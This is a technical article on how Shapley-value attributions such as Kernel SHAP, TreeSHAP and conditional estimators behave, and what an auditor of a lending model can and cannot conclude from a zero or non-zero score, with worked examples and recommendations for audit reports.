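| Rule | Scores add up | Symmetry | Null player | Linearity | Scores of two exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
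| Shapley effects | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Half each |
| Proportional marginal effects | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Half each |
| PRIME | Yes | No | Yes | No | All to one copy |
| MinShap | No | Yes | Yes | No | Zero each |
| Drop-one | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Zero each |

An auditor loses little by giving up linearity here. The axiom applies to sums of games, but the variance of two models' combined output is not generally the sum of their variances, so even Shapley effects do not add up across models.

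Proportional marginal effects also lose Young's monotonicity, the property that Datta and colleagues preferred to linearity, and this loss matters more. Suppose removing X₁ lowers the value function by 1, removing X₂ lowers it by 1 and removing both lowers it by 3. Each input scores 1.5. Now suppose removing X₂ lowers it by 2 and removing both lowers it by 4. X₁ contributes the same as before, 1 if it is removed first and 2 if it is removed second, but its score falls to 1.33. An auditor comparing two versions of a model could therefore see an input's score fall although its contributions had not changed.

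## What the software computes, and whether a zero can be measured

The examples so far computed scores from exact formulas and known distributions, but an auditor relies on a program that has only a finite dataset and often samples the coalitions. In the *shapr* paper, Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) surveyed the available packages and found that almost all compute only marginal values.

### Kernel SHAP

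The SHAP package's Kernel SHAP method works with any model. According to the SHAP documentation, it simulates a missing input by replacing it with its values from a background dataset the user supplies. The replacements do not depend on the known inputs, so the scores are marginal.

Kernel SHAP finds the scores by regression. It looks for one number per input such that, for every coalition, the average prediction plus the members' numbers comes as close as possible to v(S). The solution is the Shapley value if the regression covers all coalitions, fits the empty and full ones exactly, and gives each of the others the weight

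(n − 1) / ( C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ),

where C(n, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. With many inputs, the program fits the regression to a sample of coalitions.

Estimating scores from a sample of coalitions can give credit to an input the model ignores. Suppose a model returns X₁X₂ and ignores X₃, the background is a single row of zeros, and all three inputs are 1 in the case being explained. Then v(S) is 1 if S contains both X₁ and X₂ and 0 otherwise, so the exact scores are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. If the regression uses only the empty and full coalitions and {1}, {2}, {3} and {1, 2}, it returns 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The program would not skip coalitions in a game this small, but 16 inputs already have 65,536 of them. Permutation SHAP, which instead samples the orders in which inputs are added, avoids this error if it uses the same background rows throughout, because adding an ignored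 input then changes the value by exactly zero in every order.

Kernel SHAP can also report a zero for an input that the model uses. Since version 0.47, its default setting selects ten inputs and gives the rest zero. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used this setting on a heart-arrhythmia dataset with 278 inputs, so every explanation contained 268 zeros. Two runs for the same patient and model had, on average, only about five of their ten selected inputs in common.

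### TreeSHAP and its two modes

TreeSHAP is a faster method for models built from decision trees. Its interventional mode computes marginal values from a background dataset. Its path-dependent mode needs no dataset because it uses the number of training cases that went down each branch, which the model stores. This mode follows the branch that fits the case when a tree splits on a known input, but takes both branches and weights them by those numbers when the input is left out.

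The result is neither the marginal nor the conditional version. In this example, two inputs agree 80 per cent of the time, with the same probabilities as before, and the model returns 1 only if both are 1. One tree can compute this function by splitting on X₁ and then, if X₁ is 1, on X₂, while another can split on X₂ first. The table shows the attributions at (1, 1), where the output is 1 and the average output is 0.4.

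| | X₁ | X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree that splits on X₁ first | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Path-dependent, tree that splits on X₂ first | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Marginal, either tree | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Conditional, either tree | 0.30 | 0.30 |

In the first tree, if only X₁ is known, the method follows the branch for X₁ = 1. In that branch, 80 per cent of the training cases have X₂ = 1, so the value is 0.8, as under the conditional rule. If only X₂ is known, the method takes both branches of the split on X₁, weighting each by half, and the value is 0.5, as under the marginal rule. The first tree therefore gives more credit to X₁, and the second gives more to X₂ for the same reason.

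*On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) constructs two trees that compute exactly the same function and fit the data almost equally well at their splits. The marginal scores are the same for both trees, but path-dependent TreeSHAP ranks different inputs first for a non-negligible part of the data. The paper also shows that the path-dependent scores do not approach either the marginal or the conditional scores, even with very large datasets.

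Whether an input that doesn't affect the output gets zero can also depend on the tree's structure. If a tree splits only on X₁ and returns its value, path-dependent TreeSHAP gives X₂ zero. Another tree can return X₁ in every case but split on X₂ first and then on X₁ in both branches. With that tree, X₂ gets 0.15 at (1, 1).

According to the SHAP documentation, the default since version 0.47 has been the interventional mode if the user supplies background data and the path-dependent mode otherwise. In shapiq, another Python package, the path-dependent mode is the default. An auditor who receives a table of "TreeSHAP values" therefore needs to ask which mode produced it and which model output it explains. For an XGBoost classifier, the default output is the log odds, and an input that the model uses may score zero on that scale but not on the probability scale.

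### Too few matching cases

The R package shapr, which also works from Python, specialises in conditional values. Its documentation lists ten ways to estimate them, but one, called "independence", ignores the known inputs and so returns marginal values.

There are so many methods because the quantity is hard to estimate. Every coalition except the empty and full ones requires its own conditional expectation. The obvious estimate is the model's average output over the cases that match the applicant on the known inputs, but there may be no other matching cases. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a bank looking for customers with a credit score of exactly 3.879 and an income of exactly $112,643.

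As with the diabetes data, if no other row shares any of the applicant's values, knowing any one input leaves the applicant as the only match, and every input gets equal credit. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that this happens for any model, so the scores contain no information about which inputs the model uses.

Equal credit can also be correct. In another of Sundararajan and Najmi's examples, a model returns y² and ignores x. Both inputs are 5 in a tiny fraction of the population, and for everyone else x is 1 and y is equally likely to be 1 or 2. At (5, 5) the output is 25 and the average output is close to 2.5, so each input gets about 11.25. The conditional credit for x is correct here because x = 5 implies y = 5 in the population. A dataset with only one case at x = 5 cannot show whether x = 5 determines y in the population or only in that sample.

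Zhao and colleagues give an example of the second possibility. Their model returns 10X₂. X₁ is an independent input that the model does not use, so the true score of X₁ is zero under both versions. In a sample of 100 cases, one case has X₂ = 1 and X₁ = 5, a value far from X₁ in all the other cases. That case is the only match for X₁ = 5, and its output is 10, so the estimate gives X₁ half the credit, a score of about 5.

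### Ways of estimating conditional values

*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) sorts the estimators into six families. The first four fill in the left-out inputs and average the model's outputs. The last two train a regression to predict the model's output from the known inputs alone, which works because the conditional expectation is the prediction that minimizes mean squared error.

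| Family | How it estimates v(S) | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Fills in values from random cases | Gives marginal values |
| Empirical | Fills in values from similar cases | Few cases are similar on many inputs |
| Parametric | Assumes a form for the joint distribution, such as the normal | Large errors if the form is wrong |
| Generative | Trains a model to produce values that fit the known ones | Many runs of the model for each explanation |
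| Separate regression | Trains one regression per coalition | 65,534 regressions for 16 inputs |
| Surrogate regression | Trains one regression for all coalitions | 65,534 training rows per original case for 16 inputs |

If an analyst loosens the empirical method's standard for similarity so that more cases qualify, its estimates move towards the marginal estimates, and equal them when every case counts as similar.

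Olsen and colleagues found in simulations that parametric methods were the most accurate when their assumptions about the distribution were right or nearly right. When the distribution is unknown, as it is for most real data, they recommend either a generative method or a regression similar in form to the model under study. Regression methods often train slowly but then produce explanations quickly, while the reverse is true of methods that fill in values.

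On real data, the correct conditional scores are unknown. The shapr package can still compare estimators by the mean squared error between their values of v(S) and the model's actual outputs, and the estimator with the smallest error is the best of those tried. But even the true conditional expectation would have some error, because the known inputs do not fully determine the output. An analyst who does not know how large that error is cannot tell how accurate the best estimator is.

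The choice of method can also push an input's credit wrongly toward zero. One generative method, ctree, grows a decision tree that predicts the left-out inputs from the known ones, and it splits only where a statistical test finds a significant relationship. In a small dataset, a weak but real correlation can fail the test, so an input the model doesn't read may get almost no credit when it should get a little for that correlation.

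### Two sources of error

Zhao and colleagues divide the error in a conditional score into two parts. Write v̂ for the estimate from the available data and v* for what the same method would give with unlimited data. Then

φ(v̂) − φ(v) = [ φ(v̂) − φ(v*) ] + [ φ(v*) − φ(v) ].

They call the first bracket observation bias, which comes from having too few cases. They call the second structural bias, which comes from wrong assumptions and does not shrink as the dataset grows. Stronger assumptions usually reduce observation bias but can increase structural bias. They count the gap between marginal and conditional scores as structural bias, although it is an error only for someone who wants conditional scores.

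Path-dependent TreeSHAP shows how structural bias arises. If a tree splits at X₁ = 10, the method treats a value of 8 only as being below 10. It discards the rest of the information, no matter how many cases there are.

They also measured both kinds of error on real data. For census records, they compared the scores of hours worked per week and minutes worked per week. These contain the same information, so their true conditional scores are equal. The marginal methods gave all the credit to hours. A surrogate regression, here a neural network, gave credit to both but in unequal amounts, and the difference between its two scores is estimation error.

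Another test added a noise input that was independent of everything else. Its values came from a standard normal distribution 99.9 per cent of the time and from one centred on 10 otherwise. The true conditional score is zero in every case, but the surrogate regression gave the noise input high scores when its value was near 10. The training sets had 15,379 and 32,561 cases, so only about 15 and 33 would have had such a value. Even a large dataset can contain too few cases like the one under study, and an input the model does not read is most likely to get false credit when the person being assessed has unusual values.

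### Confidence intervals for an importance of zero

An estimate from finite data will rarely be exactly zero, so an auditor needs to know which small values are compatible with zero. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, published in September 2026, provides confidence intervals for importance over a whole dataset. It values a coalition by how closely the conditional expectation matches the model's output, in mean square. By the law of total variance, this value differs only by a constant from the variance the coalition explains, so the importance is the Shapley effect. An input's Shapley effect is zero only if the input is uninformative in every coalition, so it is meaningful to test whether the effect is zero.

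The method splits the data into three parts. For each part, it uses the other two to fit a model of how the inputs depend on one another. Then, for each case in the held-out part, it draws 30 random orders of arrival and estimates how much the input reduces the squared error when it arrives. The average over all cases estimates the input's importance, and the variation between cases gives the standard error. The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

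The method estimates each conditional expectation from 20 random draws, so the error contains random noise, and squaring it gives a value that is too large on average. To correct this bias, which matters for small values, the method splits the draws into two halves, calculates the error from each half and multiplies the two results. The noise in the two halves is independent, so it cancels on average. An estimate can therefore fall slightly below zero, although a true Shapley effect cannot.

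In simulations with 500 cases and five independent, normally distributed inputs, the intervals contained the true value 91 to 96 per cent of the time, depending on the input. A test for zero importance gave a false positive in 5 per cent of 80 simulations. In 99 per cent of the simulations, it detected an input responsible for about 3 per cent of the output's variance.

Smaller effects are harder to distinguish from zero. In a model whose output had a variance of 6, the intervals for inputs with no effect were about 0.08 wide, so they extended about 0.04 above the estimate. By the formula behind Shapley's joke, an input the model does not read would have an importance of 0.04 if its correlation with the model's main input were 0.14. With 500 cases, the test could easily miss such an input. A non-significant result does not establish that the importance is zero, but an auditor can report the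 upper end of the interval as a plausible upper limit.

The theory does not cover an importance of exactly zero, because it assumes that an input's contribution varies from case to case, and when the importance is zero, every contribution is zero. The paper acknowledges this and relies on the simulations to show that the test works there. The theory also requires the inputs to have a continuous joint density, which rules out exact copies of inputs and categorical inputs such as recorded sex, and it assumes that the fitted model of the dependence between inputs approaches the true one quickly enough.

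When two inputs had a correlation of 0.9, their 95 per cent intervals contained the true values only 73 and 68 per cent of the time, and larger samples did not fix this. The standard error was too small because the conditional distributions of nearly identical inputs are hard to estimate. When the fitted model assumed the wrong form of dependence, the intervals for the two dependent inputs contained the true values 80 and 88 per cent of the time. For correlations of about 0.9 or more, the paper recommends reporting a single importance value for the whole group of correlated inputs or calculating the standard error by resampling the data.

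Another simulation used a model that computed 2X₁ + X₃ and did not use X₂, whose correlation with X₁ was 0.8. The true conditional importance of X₂ was 1.28, and the test found it significant in all 60 runs. A marginal version of the test, for which the true importance was zero, found it significant in 5 per cent of runs. The simulation contradicts the paper's claim that its conditional results are a valid statement of which inputs the model uses internally, because the conditional test found X₂ significant although the model does not use it.

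These intervals apply to importance over a dataset. The paper gives no intervals for one applicant's scores. Those would have to rely on the few cases that resemble the applicant.

### Repeating the calculation on a fixed model

Hwang and colleagues measured how much SHAP scores vary across repeated calculations for the same model and case. They ran each calculation five times. In their main experiments, each run used a new background sample of 100 cases, a size common in SHAP's own tutorials.

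For one applicant in a German credit dataset, a neural network put the probability of bad credit at 0.94. The applicant's number of existing credit lines received an attribution of about 0.004 in at least three of the five runs and 0.084 in another, and its rank among the 16 inputs varied from second to eleventh. An auditor who ran the program once could have called this input negligible or listed it among the main reasons for the refusal. The program sampled at most 1,024 of the 65,536 possible coalitions of inputs, which may explain part of the variation.

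In a larger credit dataset with ten inputs, the top input differed among the five runs for 68 per cent of 9,000 applicants. The top three inputs differed in 49 per cent of pairs of runs with 100 background cases, but in only 19 per cent with 1,600.

They also compared marginal and conditional estimates on the records of 79 patients from a diabetes dataset with eight inputs, a different dataset from Sundararajan and Najmi's. The table shows how often at least two of the five runs had different top inputs.

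| Model | Conditional | Marginal |
|---|---|---|
| FT-Transformer, a neural network designed for tables | 10.1% (8 patients) | 13.9% (11 patients) |
| Standard neural network | 12.7% (10 patients) | 16.5% (13 patients) |

The difference is three patients for each model, and the settings were not equal. The conditional method, ctree, used all 313 training cases and 1,000 random draws, while the marginal method used 100 background cases at a time. Hwang and colleagues therefore say the comparison does not isolate the effect of conditioning. When they gave the marginal method all 313 training cases, the disagreement between its runs nearly disappeared. With only eight inputs, the program could also go through every coalition, so no important source of randomness remained.

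More computation can also make the results of conditional runs match, but those results can still be wrong. All five conditional runs used the same 313 patients, so any misleading pattern in those records affected every run. Repeating the runs measures the noise from random draws but not the observation and structural biases that Zhao and colleagues describe.

Marginal scores can also be consistent between runs yet differ from those computed with the full dataset. The SHAP documentation suggests summarising a large background with k-means, which replaces it with a few typical cases. This greatly reduced the variation between runs. But for a decision tree on the larger credit dataset, the top three inputs differed from those for the full background in 89 per cent of comparisons, compared with 6 per cent for random samples of the same size. The summary changes the distribution used to fill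 in the left-out inputs, which changes the scores of the inputs the model reads. An input the model doesn't read still gets a marginal score of exactly zero with any background, provided the program uses every coalition.

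## What an auditor may conclude from a zero or a non-zero score

An auditor can answer only some questions with an attribution score, even one computed exactly. Someone who asks whether a lender's model "uses" rent may want to know any of four things, and each can be tested more directly than with an attribution.

| Audit question | Direct test |
|---|---|
| Does the program read this input? | Inspect the code, or change the input while trying many values of the others |
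| Would changing it alone change this decision? | Edit the record and run the model again |
| Does it carry information about the output? | Compare average outputs among people with different values of the input, both overall and within groups that share other values |
| Is it needed once the others are known? | Try to predict the output from the other inputs |

If changing an input alone changes a decision, the program must read that input. But a program can also read an input that could not have changed a particular decision. For example, the lender's model reads income and refuses everyone under 18, so no income would have changed the 16-year-old's refusal. An input the program does not read can still carry information, as rent does when the model reads only income.

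*Shapley Explanations*, an online chapter that matches Shapley methods to questions, contrasts two questions an applicant might ask, "What if I say on the form that my income is higher?" and "What if I earn more?" A person who earns more may also save more, which would change a second input. The chapter recommends the marginal version for questions about the model and conditional versions for questions about the world. That is a sensible way to choose, but a marginal score averages over many coalitions, so an auditor who wants to know what a different entry on the form would do should enter it and run the model.

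### What each score establishes

The table applies to exact scores. A program that samples coalitions or uses path-dependent TreeSHAP can give a non-zero score to an input that never affects the model's output.

| Score | What follows |
|---|---|
| Marginal, non-zero | The program reads the input, though perhaps only at combinations that never occur |
| Marginal, zero for one person | Nothing certain |
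| Marginal, zero for everyone in the data | Nothing certain |
| Marginal, zero at every combination of the values in the data | The input has no effect at any of those combinations |
| Conditional, non-zero | The input adds information to at least one coalition |
| Conditional, zero for one person | Nothing certain |
| Conditional, zero for everyone in the population | The input adds no information to any coalition, so the other inputs determine the output |

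Contributions to a marginal score can cancel for everyone at once, not only for one person as in the earlier examples. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) constructs a model with two inputs, where the combinations that actually occur form a ring. The model's outputs off the ring are chosen so that the first input's marginal score is zero at every point on the ring, even though the output there depends on that input.

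A smaller example works the same way. Let X₁ be a whole number from 1 to 4, and let X₂ be either the same number or the next one, with 1 following 4. These eight combinations are equally likely, and the model returns 1 for them if X₁ is odd and −1 if it is even. For the other eight combinations, which never occur, it returns −3 if X₁ is odd and 3 if it is even.

In one case where X₁ is 1, the expected output is 0 with neither input known. With only X₁ known, the marginal rule combines it with all four values of X₂. Two of these give 1 and two give −3, so the expected output is −1. With only X₂ known, the expected output is 0, and with both known it is 1. X₁ therefore subtracts 1 if it comes first and adds 1 if it comes second. These average to zero, so X₁ scores zero and X₂ gets the full credit of 1.

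This is backwards for anyone interested in real cases. If X₂ is 2, X₁ can be 1 or 2, and the output is 1 or −1 accordingly. X₂ never changes the output in a real case. The conditional Shapley attribution gives all the credit to X₁.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that the cancellation cannot extend to every combination of the values in the data. If an input's marginal score is zero at all of them, the input has no effect at any of them. They propose shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the scores, then averaging the absolute scores. In the example, X₁'s score is 2 or −2 at the eight combinations that never occur, so its average absolute score over all sixteen is 1. They also prove that if this average is small, removing the input has little effect on the output across the shuffled combinations. A version of this result applies directly to Kernel SHAP, even when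 it estimates the true Shapley values poorly.

Shuffling makes a zero more informative, but a large average may come entirely from impossible cases. Shuffled columns also contain only values that were already in the data. Suppose a model refuses anyone who names a particular employer, and nobody in the audit data names it. The employer field then gets a marginal score of zero for everyone. Its conditional score is also zero if, in those data, employer is unrelated to the inputs that affect the output. An auditor can find the rule only by inspecting the code or by testing that employer's name.

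### An audit with four inputs

Suppose a lender's table has four columns: income (I), an exact copy of income (C), rent (P) and noise (N). Rent has a correlation of 0.6 with income, and the noise is unrelated to the other columns. The columns are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The model returns I, and the applicant's values for I, C and P are all 1.

For the conditional version, the expected output is 0 with nothing known, 0.6 with only P known, and 1 once I or C is known. N changes none of these values, so it scores 0. P comes before both I and C in a third of the orders and adds 0.6 in those, so it scores 0.2. I adds 1 in the third of the orders where it comes before both C and P, and 0.4 in the sixth where it comes after P but before C, so I scores 0.4, as does C.

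| | I | C | P | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal score | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional score | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Does the program read it? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Would changing it alone change the output? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Does it carry information about the output? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is it needed once the others are known? | No | No | No | No |

If the model returned C instead, the marginal scores would become 0, 1, 0 and 0, and the answers about reading and changing would swap between I and C. The conditional scores would stay the same, because both models give every real applicant the same output. An auditor with only the conditional scores could not tell which of the two models the lender was running, or rule out that the model also read P.

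An auditor cannot answer the question in the last row from either set of scores. I has the highest marginal score, but it isn't needed to predict the output, because C gives the same number. If I and C are both unavailable, the best prediction comes from P, which explains only 36 per cent of the output's variance.

If I and C are treated as one player, the pair has a marginal score of 1 and a conditional score of 0.7, compared with 0.8 for the sum of their separate conditional scores. P's conditional score rises from 0.2 to 0.3, because P now comes first in half of the orders instead of a third.

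### Changing the inputs directly

The auditor can learn more by editing this applicant's record. The next table adds two models that agree with the others on every real case. One returns the larger of I and C, and the other returns I + 10(I − C). All four models return 1 for this applicant and have the same conditional scores. The last three columns show the output after the auditor sets one or both values to 0, the average.

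| Model | Marginal scores of I and C | I set to 0 | C set to 0 | Both set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Larger of I and C | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| I + 10(I − C) | 11, −10 | −10 | 11 | 0 |

In the model that returns the larger of its two inputs, lowering either input alone doesn't change the output, but lowering both takes it from 1 to 0. An auditor who tested one input at a time could wrongly conclude that income didn't matter. In the last model, changing one input alone shifts the output a lot, while changing both lowers it by 1, as in the other models.

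Which of these changes matters depends on how the data reach the model. If the lender's system fills both columns from one box on the form, nobody can change I without changing C, so only the joint change could happen to an applicant. If the columns come from separate databases, an error could affect just one of them, so the single changes matter too.

The result also depends on the new value chosen. Raising I alone to 2 would have shown that the third model uses it, but a test that sets income to 0 would miss a threshold at −1. The auditor should therefore try several values, including some that are rare in the data. Testing every group of inputs is rarely possible, since 20 inputs form more than a million groups, but the auditor can use correlations and knowledge of where the columns come from to choose which groups to test.

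When a direct test finds no effect, an auditor can still use it to put an upper limit on how often a change would alter decisions. If the auditor makes the same kind of change to 3,000 randomly chosen records and every decision stays the same, then with 95 per cent confidence the change would alter fewer than about one decision in 1,000 in that population. The auditor cannot calculate such a limit from a Shapley score of zero for one applicant.

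### Repeated words and documents

Redundancy is common when the inputs are words, passages or whole documents. Some systems answer a question by retrieving documents and giving them to a language model. The model can run with a document left out, so an attribution does not need a marginal or conditional rule to replace it. Overlap between documents still causes difficulties. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) acknowledges that a step in its Shapley-style calculation unrealistically assumes that documents retrieved for the same question are independent.

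If either of two documents is enough to produce an answer, each scores 1/2, as exact copies do. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) uses the same case, with two identical models as the players, to prove that Shapley values cannot detect redundancy. Splitting the credit can be fair when the aim is to pay the documents' owners, which is the setting of *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025). But an auditor cannot conclude from a score of 1/2 that removing the document would change the answer.

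In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how often a test that removes one passage goes wrong for this reason. They asked four models questions about six-page extracts in which the necessary fact appeared more than once, for example in a chart and in a sentence restating it. When they masked only the location that the benchmark listed as the evidence, 76 to 94 per cent of the correct answers stayed correct. When they masked every location they had found, 20 to 53 per cent did. So for 41 to 56 per cent of the correct answers, the model needed the fact but not the listed location. Masking random lines of the same area changed at most about 10 per cent of answers. The samples were small, with 25 to 32 correct answers per model, but the effect was large in all four.

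Yuan and colleagues point out that neither kind of masking shows which copy a model read. If the answer stays the same when one copy is missing, the model may have read only the other copy, or it may be able to use either, like the model that returns the larger of I and C. If the answer also stays the same when only the other copy is missing, the model can evidently use either, but the auditor still doesn't know which one it used when both were present.

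They also tested ContextCite, a method that removes random sets of passages and fits a linear model to the results. A listed passage with a copy got about a third of the score of one without, but all the copies together got about as much as a single passage without copies. Grouping the copies therefore recovers most of the credit, provided the auditor can find them. Their automatic detector found only about 55 per cent of the pages that held copies elsewhere in the documents. Even so, masking the copies it found in the extracts closed 78 per cent of the gap between masking one location and masking them all.

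Another approach is to score each passage only by the information it adds to all the others. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, illustrate it with someone who asks three people the way to a café. Two say to turn left, one disagrees, and the person turns left. The researchers say the explanation should credit the first adviser and give almost nothing to the one who repeated the advice. But they also prove that their formula gives exact duplicates a score of zero each, as the drop-one rule does. An auditor who read zero as "played no part" would dismiss both pieces of advice that could have led to the left turn.

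Sengupta and colleagues also state that adding a redundant passage leaves the scores of the original passages unchanged. An exact duplicate is a counterexample, since adding it reduces the original's score to zero.

### Masking the words that SHAP flags

In *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) used SHAP scores to decide what a language model should not learn from. They trained the model on clinical notes to predict whether patients would go home the day after spine surgery. The data covered 1,956 operations, with next-day discharge after 438. Some notes mention the planned discharge, so the model can learn to repeat the staff's decision instead of judging the patient's condition.

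Cho and colleagues computed SHAP scores for the words in the training notes. They masked the highest-scoring words that also matched a prepared list of discharge terms, then retrained the model.

| | Before masking | After masking and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ranking a random next-day discharge above a random longer stay | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Share of next-day discharges found | 0.68 | 0.57 |
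| Share of positive predictions that were correct | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Mean squared error of the predicted probabilities | 0.093 | 0.071 |

Cho and colleagues conclude that the new model relies less on explicit discharge language and makes more cautious, better-calibrated predictions. The figures support the claim about predictions better than the claim about reliance. They acknowledge that they cannot rule out a similar effect from any masking, because they did not try masking random words. They also left the test notes unmasked and did not report how much the predictions depended on the flagged words in those notes.

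Masking a word may not remove its cue, because other words can carry the same cue. In an example from Cho and colleagues, the audit masks only "tomorrow" in "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled", which leaves "likely home" in place. They accept that a model may infer masked words from context. Redundancy can also keep words from being selected for masking. If any one of five phrases in a note is enough for the prediction, each gets a fifth of the credit, and all five may fall below the threshold.

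A direct test would keep the original model and mask words in notes it had not seen during training. The auditor could mask the flagged words, then every phrase about discharge, then the same number of random words, and compare the predictions. This would measure the original model's reliance on discharge language as a group. Retraining would instead measure how well a new model can do when its training notes lack those words.

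### What analysts did with the scores

People who review individual cases may also treat attribution scores as evidence. In the experiment reported in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. They saw the model's risk score, usually with a chart of the four inputs that had the largest attributions and short, automatically generated reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high". The study compared eight versions of the Shapley value against showing no explanation.

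No version of the attributions reliably improved the accuracy of decisions. Conditional attributions raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58 per cent, while the 11 per cent rise for marginal attributions was within the margin of error. Two other versions, including one that replaced left-out inputs with their averages, raised confidence by about as much as the conditional version, so the effect is not specific to conditioning.

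The choice of Shapley version matters because the reasons are generated automatically. In the four-input audit, a chart of conditional scores would include rent, and the text might say that the applicant's rent is high, even though the model ignores rent. An analyst could easily conclude that high rent affected the model's score. Participants in the study judged the cases but were not asked which inputs the model used, so the study did not test for this mistake.

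The scores on the charts were also estimates, because the researchers trained neural networks to produce them quickly. These networks identified the correct top input 63 per cent of the time for the conditional version and 80 per cent for the marginal one, so some of the difference between versions may come from estimation error.

### One model or a way of training models

An audit can concern the model a lender is running now, or the procedure that produced it and will produce the next one. Suppose the lender's training procedure is equally likely to return a model that reads I or a model that reads C. The marginal scores of I and C are 1 and 0 for the model that reads I, and 0 and 1 for the model that reads C. Each pair is correct for its own model. The average scores, 0.5 for each input, describe the procedure but neither model.

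*The Attribution Impossibility* measured how often this kind of change happens by training 20 tree-based models, which differed only in the random seed, on each of 77 public datasets. It counted a dataset as unstable if two inputs with a correlation above 0.5 swapped places in the SHAP ranking in more than a tenth of the models. By this standard, 52 datasets (68 per cent) were unstable. In a dataset of tumour measurements, a perimeter and an area with a correlation of 0.98 changed order at a rate of 48 per cent.

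These reversals do not mean that the ranking is wrong for any single model. The paper acknowledges that such a ranking "faithfully reflects that specific model". But it also calls an audit for reliance on a proxy a coin flip, and says that the conclusion depends on the seed rather than on the model's actual reliance. This does not follow, because the seed can change what the model relies on. Two auditors who examine models from different seeds can reach opposite conclusions and both be right. An auditor makes a mistake by applying the result for one model to another model, or to the whole procedure.

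The 68 per cent figure also counts every reversal, however small the difference between the two scores, so it does not measure how much reliance changes. The sample code in the paper runs TreeSHAP without background data, which selects the path-dependent mode. If the survey did the same, some reversals may come from the layout of the trees rather than the functions they compute. In the tumour experiment, each model also had its own test cases. When every model had the same test cases, the number of unstable pairs fell from 162 to 102 out of 435.

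Correlation alone does not make a ranking unstable. In a dataset of 32,581 loans, the ranking was stable for all three correlated pairs because one input in each pair clearly mattered more than the other.

The paper reports that switching to conditional scores does not help when two inputs have equal effects. Its experiment does not test this, because the scores were computed with the SHAP package's interventional mode, which gives marginal scores. If two inputs are nearly copies of each other, their conditional scores are nearly equal whichever one the model uses. Which input scores higher may still change from one model to the next, but the change means little.

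Retraining a model can change the main reason an applicant is given for a refusal. In a simulation with 10,000 loan applications and 25 models, that reason depended on which model the lender consulted for 43 per cent of the refused applicants. The paper recommends averaging the absolute scores over at least 25 models and reporting inputs with level scores as tied. This helps show what the training procedure tends to produce, but it does not explain a particular refusal, because the other 24 models had no part in that decision. Tied inputs are also not interchangeable in the deployed model. If that model uses only I, correcting an error in C will not help the applicant.

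### What an audit report should state

An audit report should identify the exact model and the output being explained, whether a probability, a score or a decision. It should also name the version of the Shapley value and the software's mode, because "SHAP" alone doesn't specify either. If the attributions are conditional, the report should say how the auditor estimated them. Readers need these details to check the audit's conclusions.

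In the report, the auditor should also describe the background data, including the number of rows, the population they come from and any important values they lack. The auditor should state whether the program used every coalition or a sample, and how much the scores changed across repeated calculations. The report should list the columns that counted as players, the groups the auditor formed and the correlations that led to them.

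For direct tests, the auditor should report which inputs were changed, alone and together, what values they were changed to, and how many records were tested. If the auditor makes a claim about the training procedure, they should also report how many retrained models support it and present those models' results separately from the deployed model's.

In the four-input audit, the auditor could report that the deployed model reads income, and that setting income to its average lowers this applicant's score from 1 to 0. The auditor could add that the tested changes to the copy, the rent and the noise column, alone or together, had no effect while income stayed the same. The auditor could also cite rent's conditional score of 0.2 as evidence that rent helps predict the model's output, while noting that the score does not show that the model reads rent. For a column with a score of zero, the auditor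 should give the values tested and the number of records, and should say that the model does not use the column only after confirming this in the code.
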